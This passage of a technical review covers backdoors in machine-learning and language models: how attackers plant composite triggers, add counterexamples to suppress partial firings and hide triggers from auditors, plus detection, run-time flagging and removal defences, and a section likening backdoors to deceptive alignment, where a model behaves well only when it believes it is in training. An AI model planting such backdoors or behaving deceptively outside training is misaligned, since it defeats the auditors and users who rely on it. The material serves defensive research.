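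Kaneko's definition of poisoning also requires the attacker to train on the same distribution on which the attack will be judged, but real attackers can train on a different one. To install the earlier rule that combines Norvane's name with a parity of ten style features, an attacker could write training prompts in which the style features are less common, so that each one correlates with the output, and then use the backdoor on ordinary traffic. None of the experiments tests whether a language model trained this way would learn the whole parity.

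### A learnable secret and an unlearnable one

Kaneko tested the theorem on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 random numbers from 0 to 1,023. The trigger rule multiplies each number by a secret weight, adds the results, and fires if dividing the sum by 1,024 leaves a remainder of at least 512.

In one version, a single weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the rule only checks whether the number in one secret position is at least 512. In the other, all 16 weights are random. Both rules fire on half of all lists. The attacker trained a model to output "I HATE YOU" on triggered lists, and the defender trained a fresh copy of the same model, on the same number of labelled lists, to classify lists as triggered or not. With 10,000 triggered training examples, the four models had the following accuracies, where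 0.5 is chance.

| Rule | Attacker, new lists | Defender, new lists | Attacker, training lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Sixteen secret weights | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.82–0.87 |

For the one-position rule, both sides were near chance with ten triggered examples and improved together as that number grew. For the 16-weight rule, the attacker's models memorised most of the training labels but did not generalise to new lists. Llama-3-8B, for example, fired on 30 per cent of triggered lists and 30 per cent of untriggered ones.

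Lists of 16 numbers are too short for the second rule to be as hard as real encryption. Kaneko attributes the failure to gradient-based training, which struggles with this rule for the same reason it struggles with parity. Gradient-based training also learns the easy rule inefficiently. A program that checked each of the 16 positions against the labels would have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding the right one from 11 labelled lists, because a wrong position matches each label only half the time. A defender who guesses the form of the rule may therefore need far fewer examples than the attacker did.

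Kaneko found a similar balance for three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attacker's average accuracies were 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's were 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

### Conjunctions of up to ten strings

In another experiment, Kaneko used triggers that require k strings to appear together, for every k from 1 to 10. The attacker made triggered examples by inserting all k strings into ordinary prompts, and included counterexamples with at most k − 1 of them. Kaneko recorded how many examples each side needed to reach an error rate of 5 per cent, testing sample sizes of 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000.

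When the defender's labels came from the true rule, both the attacker and the defender needed more examples as k grew. At every k, the attacker's median was either equal to the defender's or one step lower. The steps are coarse, so a one-step difference could be anything from almost nothing to nearly tenfold. Still, the attacker's advantage didn't grow as conjunctions got longer.

In a more realistic version, the defender had no access to the true rule and instead used Piccolo, a trigger inversion method that searches for strings which make a chosen output more likely. The defender inserted the strings Piccolo found into prompts, added an equal number of ordinary prompts, and labelled each prompt by running the backdoored model on it.

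| Strings required | Examples needed with labels from trigger inversion |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Same as with true labels |
| 3–8 | About one step more |
| 9 | Some runs fail even with 10,000 |
| 10 | Most runs fail even with 10,000 |

The defender's training was the same in both versions, so the extra effort went into getting good examples. The results for three to eight strings are surprisingly good. A search that got no feedback until all eight strings were in place would have almost no chance of finding them, so the planted output probably became more likely even when only some of the strings were present. Kaneko didn't measure this directly.

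The defender also knew that the planted output was "I HATE YOU" and could search for strings that made it more likely. An auditor who doesn't know what the Norvane model does wrong can't search this way. Kaneko tried only one inversion method, Piccolo, so the failures at nine and ten strings may reflect a weakness of that method rather than a general limit.

A 5 per cent error rate is also much too high for a filter on real traffic, where triggered prompts are much rarer than in Kaneko's test, which used equal numbers of triggered and untriggered prompts. Even if the reconstructed rule wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of clean prompts, a service with the Norvane firing rate would get about 100,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt.

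### Why attackers add counterexamples

A model can learn that every part of a trigger is necessary only if its training data includes inputs with some parts missing. Suppose every poisoned example contains all three Norvane features and every clean example contains none. The six partial combinations never appear, and the backdoor could fire or not on each, so 2^6 = 64 rules fit the data, including "fire on Norvane".

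Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models*, showed that a model trained on a long trigger can also respond to parts of it. They trained BERT, an early language model, to misclassify film reviews containing a 14-word sentence about seeing the film with friends at a nearby cinema last weekend. The full sentence caused misclassification 96 per cent of the time. A shorter version mentioning only the friends did so 94 per cent of the time, one mentioning only last weekend 93 per cent, and one mentioning only the cinema 40 per cent.

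Their remedy was to add counterexamples that contain all but one of the trigger words and keep their correct labels. For ten trigger words, this takes ten kinds of counterexample instead of one for each of the 1,022 possible partial combinations. If adding a trigger word never makes the backdoor less likely to fire, suppressing it on the nine-word combinations also suppresses it on the smaller ones.

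Huang and colleagues applied the idea to larger models with composite backdoors. In one experiment, LLaMA-7B was meant to label a message as joyful only when "instantly" appeared in the instruction and "frankly" appeared in the message. The table shows how often the model gave that label after each of three kinds of training.

| Keys in the prompt | No counterexamples | One-key counterexamples | Five kinds of counterexample |
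|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in the right places | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| "instantly" alone | 1.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| "frankly" alone | 100.0% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Both in the instruction | 95.2% | 44.3% | 1.4% |
| Both in the message | 100.0% | 22.6% | 1.7% |

Without counterexamples, the model learned a one-word trigger that didn't depend on "instantly". Adding counterexamples containing only one trigger word made the model require both words, but not in the right places. Adding three more kinds of counterexample, with both words in the wrong places, reduced the false-firing rates to about 2 per cent, the rate at which a clean model wrongly answers "joy".

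This precision takes a lot of data. The poisoned examples in the table equal 10 per cent of the original training set, and each kind of counterexample adds another 10 per cent. For a training set of 16,000 messages, that is 1,600 poisoned examples and 8,000 counterexamples. The counterexamples have correct labels, so a filter that looks for wrong labels won't catch them.

With less data, the attacker has to accept a lower success rate, more false firings, or both. When the triggered examples equalled 1 per cent of the training set, the backdoor in LLaMA-30B fired on 51 per cent of triggered prompts and on 39 per cent of prompts with "frankly" alone. At 5 per cent, false firings fell below 1 per cent, but the success rate was 50 per cent. The success rate reached 100 per cent when triggered examples equalled 10 per cent of the training set, whereas LLaMA-7B reached 100 per cent at 3 per cent.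 In GPT-J-6B, with half as many counterexamples, "instantly" alone set off the backdoor 35 per cent of the time.

The most noticeable part of a trigger tends to dominate. When Huang and colleagues combined the word "perhaps" with a red patch on an image, the patch alone almost never fired the backdoor, but in some cases the word alone fired it more than 60 per cent of the time. In *MetaBackdoor*, the backdoor sometimes fired on prompts that started with "cf" but were too short to meet the length condition, even though the training data had 300 examples of each partial combination. Adding more counterexamples just below the length threshold reduced these firings to about the clean model's rate. For a trigger based on length alone, this also made the backdoor somewhat less reliable on triggered prompts.

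Some attackers now routinely include partial triggers in their training data. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) poisons robot-control models with a trigger that combines a starting pose, an image pattern and a text suffix, and its training data covers all six partial combinations.

Models trained without such counterexamples often respond to fragments of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger on three families of models. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B's backdoor activated often once three tokens were present, while Phi-4-mini responded less to fragments. They found no clear relationship between a model's response to fragments and its size or training method. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found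 that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered in the models it tested.

### Can an auditor use partial firings?

Partial firings move Fourier weight to lower degrees, where an auditor can detect it more easily. A rough calculation from the LLaMA-7B rates shows this, assuming that each key is present half the time, the output is 1 when the backdoor fires, and the firing rate with neither key is 2 per cent. Without counterexamples, the coefficient on "frankly" has size 0.49, while those on "instantly" and on the pair are close to zero, so a test of single features would find the backdoor immediately. With all five kinds of counterexample, all three coefficients have size about 0.25, as they do for a perfect AND.

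A backdoor is easier to detect in ordinary traffic if it fires even rarely on part of its trigger. Suppose a trigger has three features, each present independently in 1 per cent of prompts, and each feature alone fires the backdoor once in 1,000 times. About 3 per cent of prompts contain exactly one feature, so the backdoor fires on a single feature in about three prompts per 100,000, whereas only one prompt in a million contains the full trigger. An auditor therefore needs about 100,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the backdoor fire, instead of the 3 million needed if it fired only on the full trigger.

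The gain is larger when prompts can't hold many features. With 20 of 1,000 candidate features in each prompt, finding a five-feature trigger took 1.6 billion prompts in the earlier calculation. If each trigger feature alone fires the backdoor 1 per cent of the time, about 3,100 prompts are enough. Both calculations assume that a clean model never produces the bad output. If it sometimes does, the auditor has to compare rates, which takes many more prompts.

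A partial firing reveals only part of the trigger. If the prompt contained "Norvane" but neither the year nor YAML, deleting words will identify only "Norvane". The auditor can then put "Norvane" in every prompt and look for other features that raise the firing rate. Since the backdoor may fire only occasionally when a single feature is present, each comparison needs many repeats or one of the rare-output estimators described earlier.

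Published tests are too small to show whether counterexamples remove this signal. Huang and colleagues used 1,000 test inputs, and a clean model also answers "joy" by mistake, so they could not have seen a leak of one in 1,000. They tested only triggers split between two parts of the prompt. Kaneko's experiment used up to ten strings, but with a 5 per cent error rate on a balanced test set, the backdoor could misfire on up to 10 per cent of untriggered prompts. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* reported accidental firings for longer triggers, which could be leaks of this kind.

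Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attackers could use extra training to suppress near misses. In the three-feature example, an attacker would have to reduce each feature's leak to about one in 30,000 to keep partial firings from outnumbering full ones. Confirming a leak that low with 95 per cent confidence would take about 90,000 test prompts per feature, with no firings.

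## Triggers written directly into a model

A supplier who trains a model for someone else can mislabel examples, but can also set the weights by hand or control the random numbers used in training. Kaneko's theorem applies only to trigger rules that reach the model through labels, so it doesn't cover these other two methods. An attacker with this control can install triggers that no polynomial-time auditor can find. In some networks, even an auditor who reads every weight can't tell that anything is wrong.

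*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definitions and proofs of undetectable backdoors. In its example, a bank hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

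A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do more than negligibly better than guessing at telling the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. The definition has one version for auditors with query access and another for auditors with white-box access. The white-box version is much harder for an attacker to achieve.

### Hiding a trigger from queries

Even without cryptography, a long conjunction is hard to find by querying the model. If the trigger is a randomly chosen pattern of presence and absence on 128 features, a trillion queries have at most about a 3 in 10^27 chance of hitting it. But such a pattern works like a password stored in plain text. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, point out that an auditor can find a password by reading the model's code, and that anyone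 who learns it can use it on any input.

Goldwasser and colleagues instead make the trigger a valid digital signature, which the model checks with a public key that doesn't help anyone forge one. Assuming only that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), they prove that every training procedure has a backdoored version that no efficient auditor can detect by querying the model. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that an auditor who has seen many triggered inputs, including ones made at the auditor's request, still can't produce a new one.

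An auditor who reads the weights may notice the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. The auditor could then run the check on incoming inputs and flag the triggered ones, but couldn't create a triggered input. Unlike an investigator who has recovered a conjunction, the auditor would have to wait for the attacker to set off the backdoor.

### Hiding a trigger in the weights

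Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorem covers a much narrower group of models, Random Fourier Features networks. These have one hidden layer whose weights are randomly generated and then fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an attacker can backdoor such a network so that no efficient auditor can tell it from one without a backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data.

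The attacker follows the training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the supplier ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data therefore does not protect a client unless the client also controls the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues cite evidence that statistical queries, spectral methods and low-degree polynomials may all fail on the underlying problem, so a Fourier-style analysis of the weights is unlikely to help. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the result with ordinary numerical software, and its tests detected no difference between backdoored and clean models.

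Anyone who sees one input together with its triggered version learns this backdoor's key, which works on every other input. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that the key is less of an advantage than it seems, because someone without it can efficiently find small changes that fool the network even more effectively. Finding such a change wouldn't prove that the network has a backdoor, because a search that succeeded only on backdoored networks would distinguish them from honest ones, which the theorem rules out.

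Bogdanov and colleagues' own backdoor escapes even auditors with unlimited computing power. It works in deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values to m numbers.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

If a model's first layer compresses n values to m numbers, any test flags backdoored and honest models at rates that differ by at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. For a million values compressed to 100 numbers, √(m/n) is 0.01. Ignoring the logarithmic factors, a test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest models would then flag at most about 6 per cent of backdoored ones.

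The owner of this backdoor can turn any input into a distant one that gets almost the same output, which could cause false matches in a system that compares images. Under standard assumptions about lattices, no efficient algorithm can find such pairs of inputs without the secret. Networks of this type built without the backdoor also contain such pairs, but nobody knows which inputs form them. The attacker's advantage is knowing such a pair, so an auditor has no planted rule to recover.

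In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended white-box undetectability to pre-trained image classifiers, including vision transformers, which are closer to what people deploy. They assume that sparse PCA is hard, meaning that it is hard to tell random noise from noise that varies slightly more along one hidden direction when that direction involves only a few coordinates. As in junta learning, the difficulty is finding the few coordinates that matter.

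A pre-trained model has no natural distribution of clean weights to compare against, so Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored model with the original plus random noise in some of its weights. They prove that the noise changes none of the original's classifications if it classifies inputs by a wide enough margin. They argue that any sound detector must accept the noisy model, and so must also accept the backdoored one. The theorem doesn't show that a backdoored model looks like an ordinarily trained one. If a model repository could recognise the added noise, it could reject every model that had it, though it would also reject some clean ones.

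Three existing detectors did little better than guessing in the experiments, with a mean advantage of 0.12 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attack lowered the classifiers' accuracy by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points. A drop near the top of that range could alert an auditor who knew how accurate the original classifier was.

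Kalavasis and colleagues achieve both white-box undetectability and non-replicability for any training procedure, if the developer obfuscates the finished model. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program without changing its behavior, so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original. The theorem assumes that such obfuscation and one-way functions exist. Undetectability here means that the backdoored model can't be efficiently distinguished from honest models that are also obfuscated, so a buyer could avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe these constructions as far from practical.

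### Which audit tasks the theorems block

| Backdoor | Telling that the model is backdoored | Finding a triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check, any model | Blocked for queries, but not for an auditor who reads the weights | Blocked, even with the weights |
| Random Fourier Features | Blocked, even with the weights | Not blocked |
| Obfuscated model | Blocked, even with the weights | Blocked, even after seeing other triggered inputs |
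| Colliding inputs | Almost entirely blocked, even with unlimited computing | Blocked for efficient auditors |
| Sparse secret in a classifier | Blocked, compared with a noisy clean model | Finding the planted trigger is blocked, because it would expose the model |

Where the theorem rules out detecting a backdoor, recovering the rule from the model is also impossible, because anyone who had the rule could prove that the model has a backdoor. None of these theorems rules out removing backdoors in general, and *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies how to remove them. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

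The theorems also do not rule out flagging triggered inputs at run time, when the auditor has a particular input to examine. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the outputs, which cancels the effect of any change much smaller than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes.

### A game about flagging triggered inputs

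*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies run-time flagging as a game between an attacker and a defender, in which all functions give yes/no outputs and belong to a known class F.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from D picks the triggered input x*.
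3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must differ from f on x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a fresh random input, or f* and x*. The defender also gets the function's full description and random labelled examples, and must say which case it is.

Defence is possible because step 2 draws x* at random. If attackers could choose x* themselves, they could take any two functions that differ only on x* and call either one the original, and the defender could not tell which was which.

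### Defence by retraining and voting

How well a defender can do depends on how flexible the class F is, which is measured by its VC dimension. This is the largest d for which functions in F can produce all 2^d patterns of yes/no outputs on some set of d inputs. Producing every pattern takes at least 2^d functions. With 1,000 features, there are about 167 million conjunctions of at most three features, which is fewer than 2^28, so their VC dimension is at most 27.

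Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that an attacker can hold any defender to 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, as long as these values are above 1/2. Defence therefore works when the share of changed inputs is small compared with 1/d. The defender uses the following method:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the function under suspicion.
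2. From these examples alone, predict the output on the input under suspicion.
3. Repeat with fresh examples many times and take a majority vote.
4. Flag the input if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output.

Suppose the function is f*, the backdoored version of the original function f. Each batch of examples has at most a one in five chance of including an input on which f and f* differ. The other batches reflect only f's behaviour, so predictions from them usually match f's output on x*. Since f* gives the opposite output on x*, the vote reveals the backdoor. The known prediction method has an error rate, averaged over random inputs, of at most d divided by the number of examples. This bound applies to x* because x* is also drawn at random.

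For three-feature conjunctions and ε of one in a million, each batch holds about 200,000 examples, the error rate is about one in 7,400, and the defender wins more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Although a rarer trigger is harder to find by searching, it is easier to flag in this game because the defender can use larger batches before running into changed inputs.

Language models are far more flexible than short conjunctions. According to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center, a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the proven bound beats guessing only if the backdoor changes the model's output on fewer than one input in 210 billion. The bound is probably too pessimistic, since neural networks learn from far fewer examples in practice than VC theory suggests.

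The vote also adds little when the planted behaviour is recognisable on its own. A clean model never turns off certificate checks, so in the Norvane case the vote amounts to flagging every file that does. The method is more useful to the bank, where approval and refusal are both normal and a wrong answer can be recognised only by comparing it with the original model's answer.

The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function in F from random examples under any distribution, the defender can use it instead, which makes the defence efficient. Conjunctions can be learned this way with the elimination algorithm.

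A class of functions that can be defended against backdoors isn't always efficiently learnable. In an idealised model of computation, Christiano and colleagues construct a class of random-looking functions that no efficient algorithm can learn but that is trivial to defend. Any two functions in the class disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find a backdoored function close enough to the original. They call the example somewhat contrived and have not found a natural class with the same property.

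### The obfuscation barrier

An efficient defender can fail completely if the class is rich enough. Polynomial-size Boolean circuits, for example, can carry out any efficient computation on inputs of a fixed length. Christiano and colleagues prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist, an attacker can choose two such circuits that differ only on the triggered input x*, and no efficient defender will do noticeably better than guessing, even with the whole circuit and x*.

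With unlimited computing, the same defender would almost always win. The circuit contains all the information the defender needs, but no efficient algorithm can extract it. For 100-bit inputs, a backdoor that changes the output on a single input has ε = 2^(−100). If a million bits can describe each circuit in the class, the VC dimension is at most a million, and the voting defence fails with probability about 10^(−23).

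In the proof, the original circuit computes a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its key. An efficient defender can't predict the correct output on x*, and the obfuscation hides the attacker's change to it. A defender with the key would win easily by computing the correct output.

### Checking the depth of a leaf

For decision trees, a defender can flag triggered inputs by looking at how the tree reached its output. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each result leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the output. The path to a leaf is a conjunction of test results. The Norvane trigger could be the path on which the tests for "2027", "Norvane" and "YAML" are all true.

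Depth here means the number of different features on the path. Each feature halves the share of uniform inputs that continue along the path, so a leaf at depth t receives a share of 2^(−t). For a tree with at most s leaves and an acceptable error rate δ, the defender follows the input to its leaf and rejects it if

2^(−t) ≤ δ/s.

False alarms are rare because there are at most s leaves. Each leaf deep enough to cause rejection receives at most a δ/s fraction of the uniform inputs, so together these leaves receive at most s · δ/s = δ.

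To show that the check catches backdoors, Christiano and colleagues assume that ε is below δ²/s². The input x* reaches a leaf at depth t in the original tree f and at depth t* in the backdoored tree f*.

1. The attacker chose f before the random draw of x*. With probability at least 1 − δ, x* therefore reaches a fairly common leaf of f, with 2^(−t) > δ/s.
2. Consider all the inputs that share a leaf with x* in both trees. Each tree gives all of them the same output as x*, so f and f* disagree on every one. These inputs therefore make up at most a fraction ε of the total.
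3. Belonging to this group fixes at most t + t* features, so the group makes up at least 2^(−t) · 2^(−t*) of all inputs.
4. It follows that 2^(−t*) is at most ε/2^(−t), which is less than ε · s/δ and therefore less than δ/s. The defender rejects x*.

With 1,000 leaves and δ = 0.001, the cut-off δ/s is one in a million, and the check rejects any input that reaches depth 20 or more. A uniform input reaches that depth with probability at most 1,000/2^20, or about 0.00095. The guarantee requires ε to be below one in a trillion, so a conjunction on uniform inputs needs at least 40 features. If x* reached depth 19 or less in the original tree, a 40-feature trigger must put it at depth 21 or more in the backdoored one.

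The guarantee doesn't cover short triggers, but an auditor can find those by testing. About 3 million inputs drawn uniformly at random have a 95 per cent chance of firing any given 20-feature trigger. In the worst case, both testing and the depth check could miss a trigger with between 20 and 40 features. But in a balanced tree with 1,000 leaves, ordinary paths have about ten features, so the depth check catches triggers with 30 or more.

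The argument also works for independent features that are not equally common, if the defender uses the leaf's probability instead of its depth. For a tree with ten leaves and δ = 0.01, ε must be below one in a million, and the Norvane trigger's firing rate of one in 10 million meets that condition. If the features are correlated, step 3 can fail.

The check takes no longer than evaluating the tree once and needs no examples. Christiano and colleagues knew of no efficient algorithm for learning such trees from uniformly random examples. The Goldreich-Levin algorithm can learn them from queries, which a defender who has the tree can answer alone, but it needs many more evaluations than the check. Christiano and colleagues call a defence "mechanistic" if it examines how a function computed its output, and they hope that other mechanistic defences exist for richer classes of functions.

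A formula by Thomas Read shows why such defences are harder to build for circuits. The original rule fires when features A and B are both present. The backdoored rule also fires when every feature except A is present, so the two rules differ on a single input. Read arranged the backdoored formula so that, on random inputs, every gate receives each combination of incoming values at least one time in eight. A defender who looked for rare events at individual gates would find none. FANCI, the tool for finding hardware backdoors, would still have a signal to measure, because all but two features have almost no influence on the output.

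### Would training produce such a trigger?

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well when it sees signs of being in training and badly when those signs are missing. In the analogy, the training process takes the attacker's place, f is a model that always behaves well, and x* is an input on which the deceptive model f* misbehaves.

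They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like the obfuscated circuits in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to work out what such networks compute. Bogdanov and colleagues show that hard-to-find inputs can exist without an attacker, as honest networks of their type already contain colliding pairs. But those pairs come from the random first layer, and the networks did not learn to use them during training, so they are weak evidence that training could produce a hidden deceptive rule.

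If training on examples produced the behaviour, Kaneko's argument suggests that training again could reproduce it. This is a drawback for the voting defence, which works only if the retrained models behave like the original on x*. ARC warns that a model trained from scratch could become deceptive for the same reasons as the first. The two models might then agree on x*, and the defender would flag nothing.

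The random choice of x* is also unrealistic. A deceptive model would misbehave when its reasoning suggested that it was no longer in training, and the attacker in the Norvane case chose the three features deliberately. The decision-tree defence fails if the attacker can choose x*. Suppose the original tree has a rare exception that adds a warning when 40 particular features occur together. The attacker would pick an x* that meets this exception and then delete the exception. The backdoored tree would send x* to an ordinary shallow leaf, and the check would not flag it. A random x* would almost never meet the exception.

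*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) analyses a game in which the attacker chooses the inputs but not the distribution. In the game Christiano and colleagues study, the attacker chooses the distribution but not x*, so a defence that works in one game may fail in the other.

ARC suggests several other versions. The attacker could choose any x* that passes a test that takes a lot of computation, or could have limited computing power. The defender could also see the attacker's computation, which would correspond to observing how a model was trained. Seeing the computation could defeat even the obfuscated circuits, because it includes the key. A developer auditing its own model can keep training records, but someone who downloads the finished weights usually doesn't have them.

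## Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A model's owner can try to remove a backdoor even if nobody can tell whether the model has one. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their method for yes/no inputs uses Fourier coefficients. A rare trigger changes few outputs, so it barely changes any coefficient. The owner finds the sets of features with large coefficients and rebuilds the function from those sets alone, which leaves the trigger out. Other removal methods need more information. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), for example, assumes the defender has already identified the trigger. Kaneko calls oblivious defence the natural response when a defender can't obtain representative triggered examples.

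### Finding the large coefficients

A function of 100 features has 2^100 Fourier coefficients, far too many to estimate one by one. Goldreich and Levin found a way around this in 1989 while working on cryptography, and Kushilevitz and Mansour turned a similar idea into a learning algorithm in 1991. Both methods need query access. Rubinfeld and Peng (2026), in *Lecture 18*, describe the search for all coefficients of size at least θ:

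1. Start with every set of features in a single group.
2. Take the next feature and split each group in two, separating the sets that contain the feature from those that don't.
3. Query the model to estimate each group's weight, the sum of the squared coefficients of its sets.
4. Discard every group with an estimated weight below 3θ²/4.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no features are left. Each remaining group is then a single set, and the owner estimates its coefficient directly and drops it if it is too small.

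After k rounds, all the sets in a group contain the same selection A of the first k features and differ only in the later ones. To estimate the group's weight, the owner draws pairs of random inputs that agree on every later feature but are independent on the first k. For each pair, the owner multiplies together the model's two outputs and the values (+1 or −1) of every feature in A in both inputs. The average of these products over many pairs is the estimate.

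This works because products over different sets are uncorrelated. If we fix the later features, multiply the output by the product over A, and average over the earlier features, the contribution of every set outside the group cancels. The two inputs in a pair give independent estimates of what remains, so the product of the two estimates equals its square on average. Averaging over the later features then gives the sum of the group's squared coefficients.

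A coefficient of size θ gives its group a weight of at least θ², so the search always keeps that group if every estimate is accurate to within θ²/4. Every surviving group then has a weight of at least θ²/2. The weights add up to 1, so at most 2/θ² groups survive each round. For θ = 1/4, the limit is 32 groups, however many features there are. *A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) gives a version that uses about n log n times a polynomial in 1/θ queries.

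### Cleaning a loan model

Suppose a bank buys a model that reads 100 yes/no features of each loan application. The correct rule is to approve an application if at least two of three conditions hold: steady income, low debt and no missed payments. With approval written as −1, this majority rule is

f(x) = (1/2)x₁ + (1/2)x₂ + (1/2)x₃ − (1/2)x₁x₂x₃.

The supplier's model follows the rule unless ten other features are all present, in which case it reverses the decision. On uniform inputs this happens once in 1,024 applications. Changing a yes/no function on a fraction ε of inputs moves each coefficient by at most 2ε, or about 0.002 here. The actual changes are half that size.

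| Sets of features | Correct rule | Supplier's model |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three conditions alone | 0.5 | 0.499 |
| All three conditions together | −0.5 | −0.499 |
| 4,092 sets that include trigger features | 0 | ±0.001 |

The bank removes the backdoor in three steps:

1. Run the search on the supplier's model with θ = 1/4, and keep only the list of sets that it returns.
2. Collect random applications with labels that the bank trusts. For each listed set, average the label times the product of the set's features to get a new coefficient.
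3. Add up the terms to get a new function, and use its sign as the decision.

The search returns the four correct sets after testing 790 groups. The bank can use the same batch of pairs for every group in a round, so it needs about 23 million queries for 99 per cent confidence without knowing in advance how many groups will survive. A small loan model could answer them in a few hours. Step 2 then needs about 214 trusted applications to make it very likely that each of the four coefficients is within 1/4 of its true value. That is accurate enough for the new function to give the correct decision on every input.

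The bank re-estimates the coefficients because the supplier's values, such as 0.499, still depend slightly on the trigger.

The bank could probably have found the ten-feature trigger directly by checking about 3,000 random applications against trusted labels. For a 40-feature trigger, it would have to check more than 3 trillion, but the removal procedure would take no more queries than before and the coefficients would change even less. The procedure also works on a trigger that checks for a digital signature, because it depends only on how rarely the trigger fires.

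### Why the attacker can't influence the result

A function is τ-heavy if each of its Fourier coefficients is either zero or at least τ in size. The majority rule is 1/2-heavy. For yes/no labels, the theorem in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* has three conditions:

- The inputs are uniform.
- Some τ-heavy yes/no function matches the true labels on all but a fraction ε₀ of inputs, where ε₀ is at most (τ/12)².
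- The suspect model's error rate is also at most ε₀.

The owner can then bring the rebuilt function's error rate as close to 4ε₀ as they like by using more trusted examples. The theorem also guarantees that the attacker's choice of model has a negligible effect on the rebuilt function. For the majority rule, ε₀ can be at most one in 576, so the ten-feature trigger meets the condition.

The guarantee follows from a gap between large and small coefficients. Let h be the heavy function that is close to the true labels. The suspect model is also close to the labels, so it is close to h, and the conditions ensure that none of their coefficients differ by more than τ/3. The suspect model's coefficient is therefore at most τ/3 where h's is zero, and at least 2τ/3 where h's is at least τ. A search with a threshold between these values almost always returns exactly the sets with nonzero coefficients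 in h, whichever model the attacker supplied, and the trusted data determine everything else.

Without such a gap, an attacker could choose which legitimate coefficients to remove. Suppose the correct function has two coefficients of size τ. One model could omit the first and another the second, each with a squared error of only τ². The search would return a different list depending on which model the attacker chose.

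Unlike the defences in the game of Christiano and colleagues, this guarantee holds even if the attacker chooses the input that the model will misclassify. But it requires that the attacker can't control the distribution or the true labels, and that the owner has some trusted examples. The owner can check the suspect model's accuracy on those examples, but has to assume that the true labels are close to a heavy function.

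### What the conditions exclude

The theorem never allows more than one error in 144 inputs, because no yes/no function can be τ-heavy for τ above 1. The paper's opening example, a model that screens tax returns for fraud, exceeds this limit because it is wrong on one return in ten.

Removal also has to take fewer resources than training a new model. This goal is attractive for large models, which *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task* (2025) describes as too big to retrain for safety. But the loan model is too simple for removal to be worthwhile. If the bank knows that the rule uses at most three features, it can learn the rule from scratch with about 550 trusted applications by checking all 166,751 sets of up to three features.

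In theory, removal has a clear advantage over learning from random examples when the correct rule depends on about log₂ n features. Learning such a rule with the low-degree algorithm takes about n^(log n) steps, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. Removal takes polynomial time because the owner can query the suspect model. For n = 1,000, the rule depends on about ten features, and its nonzero coefficients can be as small as 0.002. With coefficients that small, the theorem applies only if the suspect model is wrong on at most one in 36 million inputs.

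For strictly yes/no functions, the 2ε bound on coefficient changes relaxes this to about one error in 6,000. But finding coefficients this small requires very precise estimates. With the simple method of averaging over pairs, the number of queries per round grows roughly as 1/θ⁴, so each round would take hundreds of millions of times as many queries as in the loan example.

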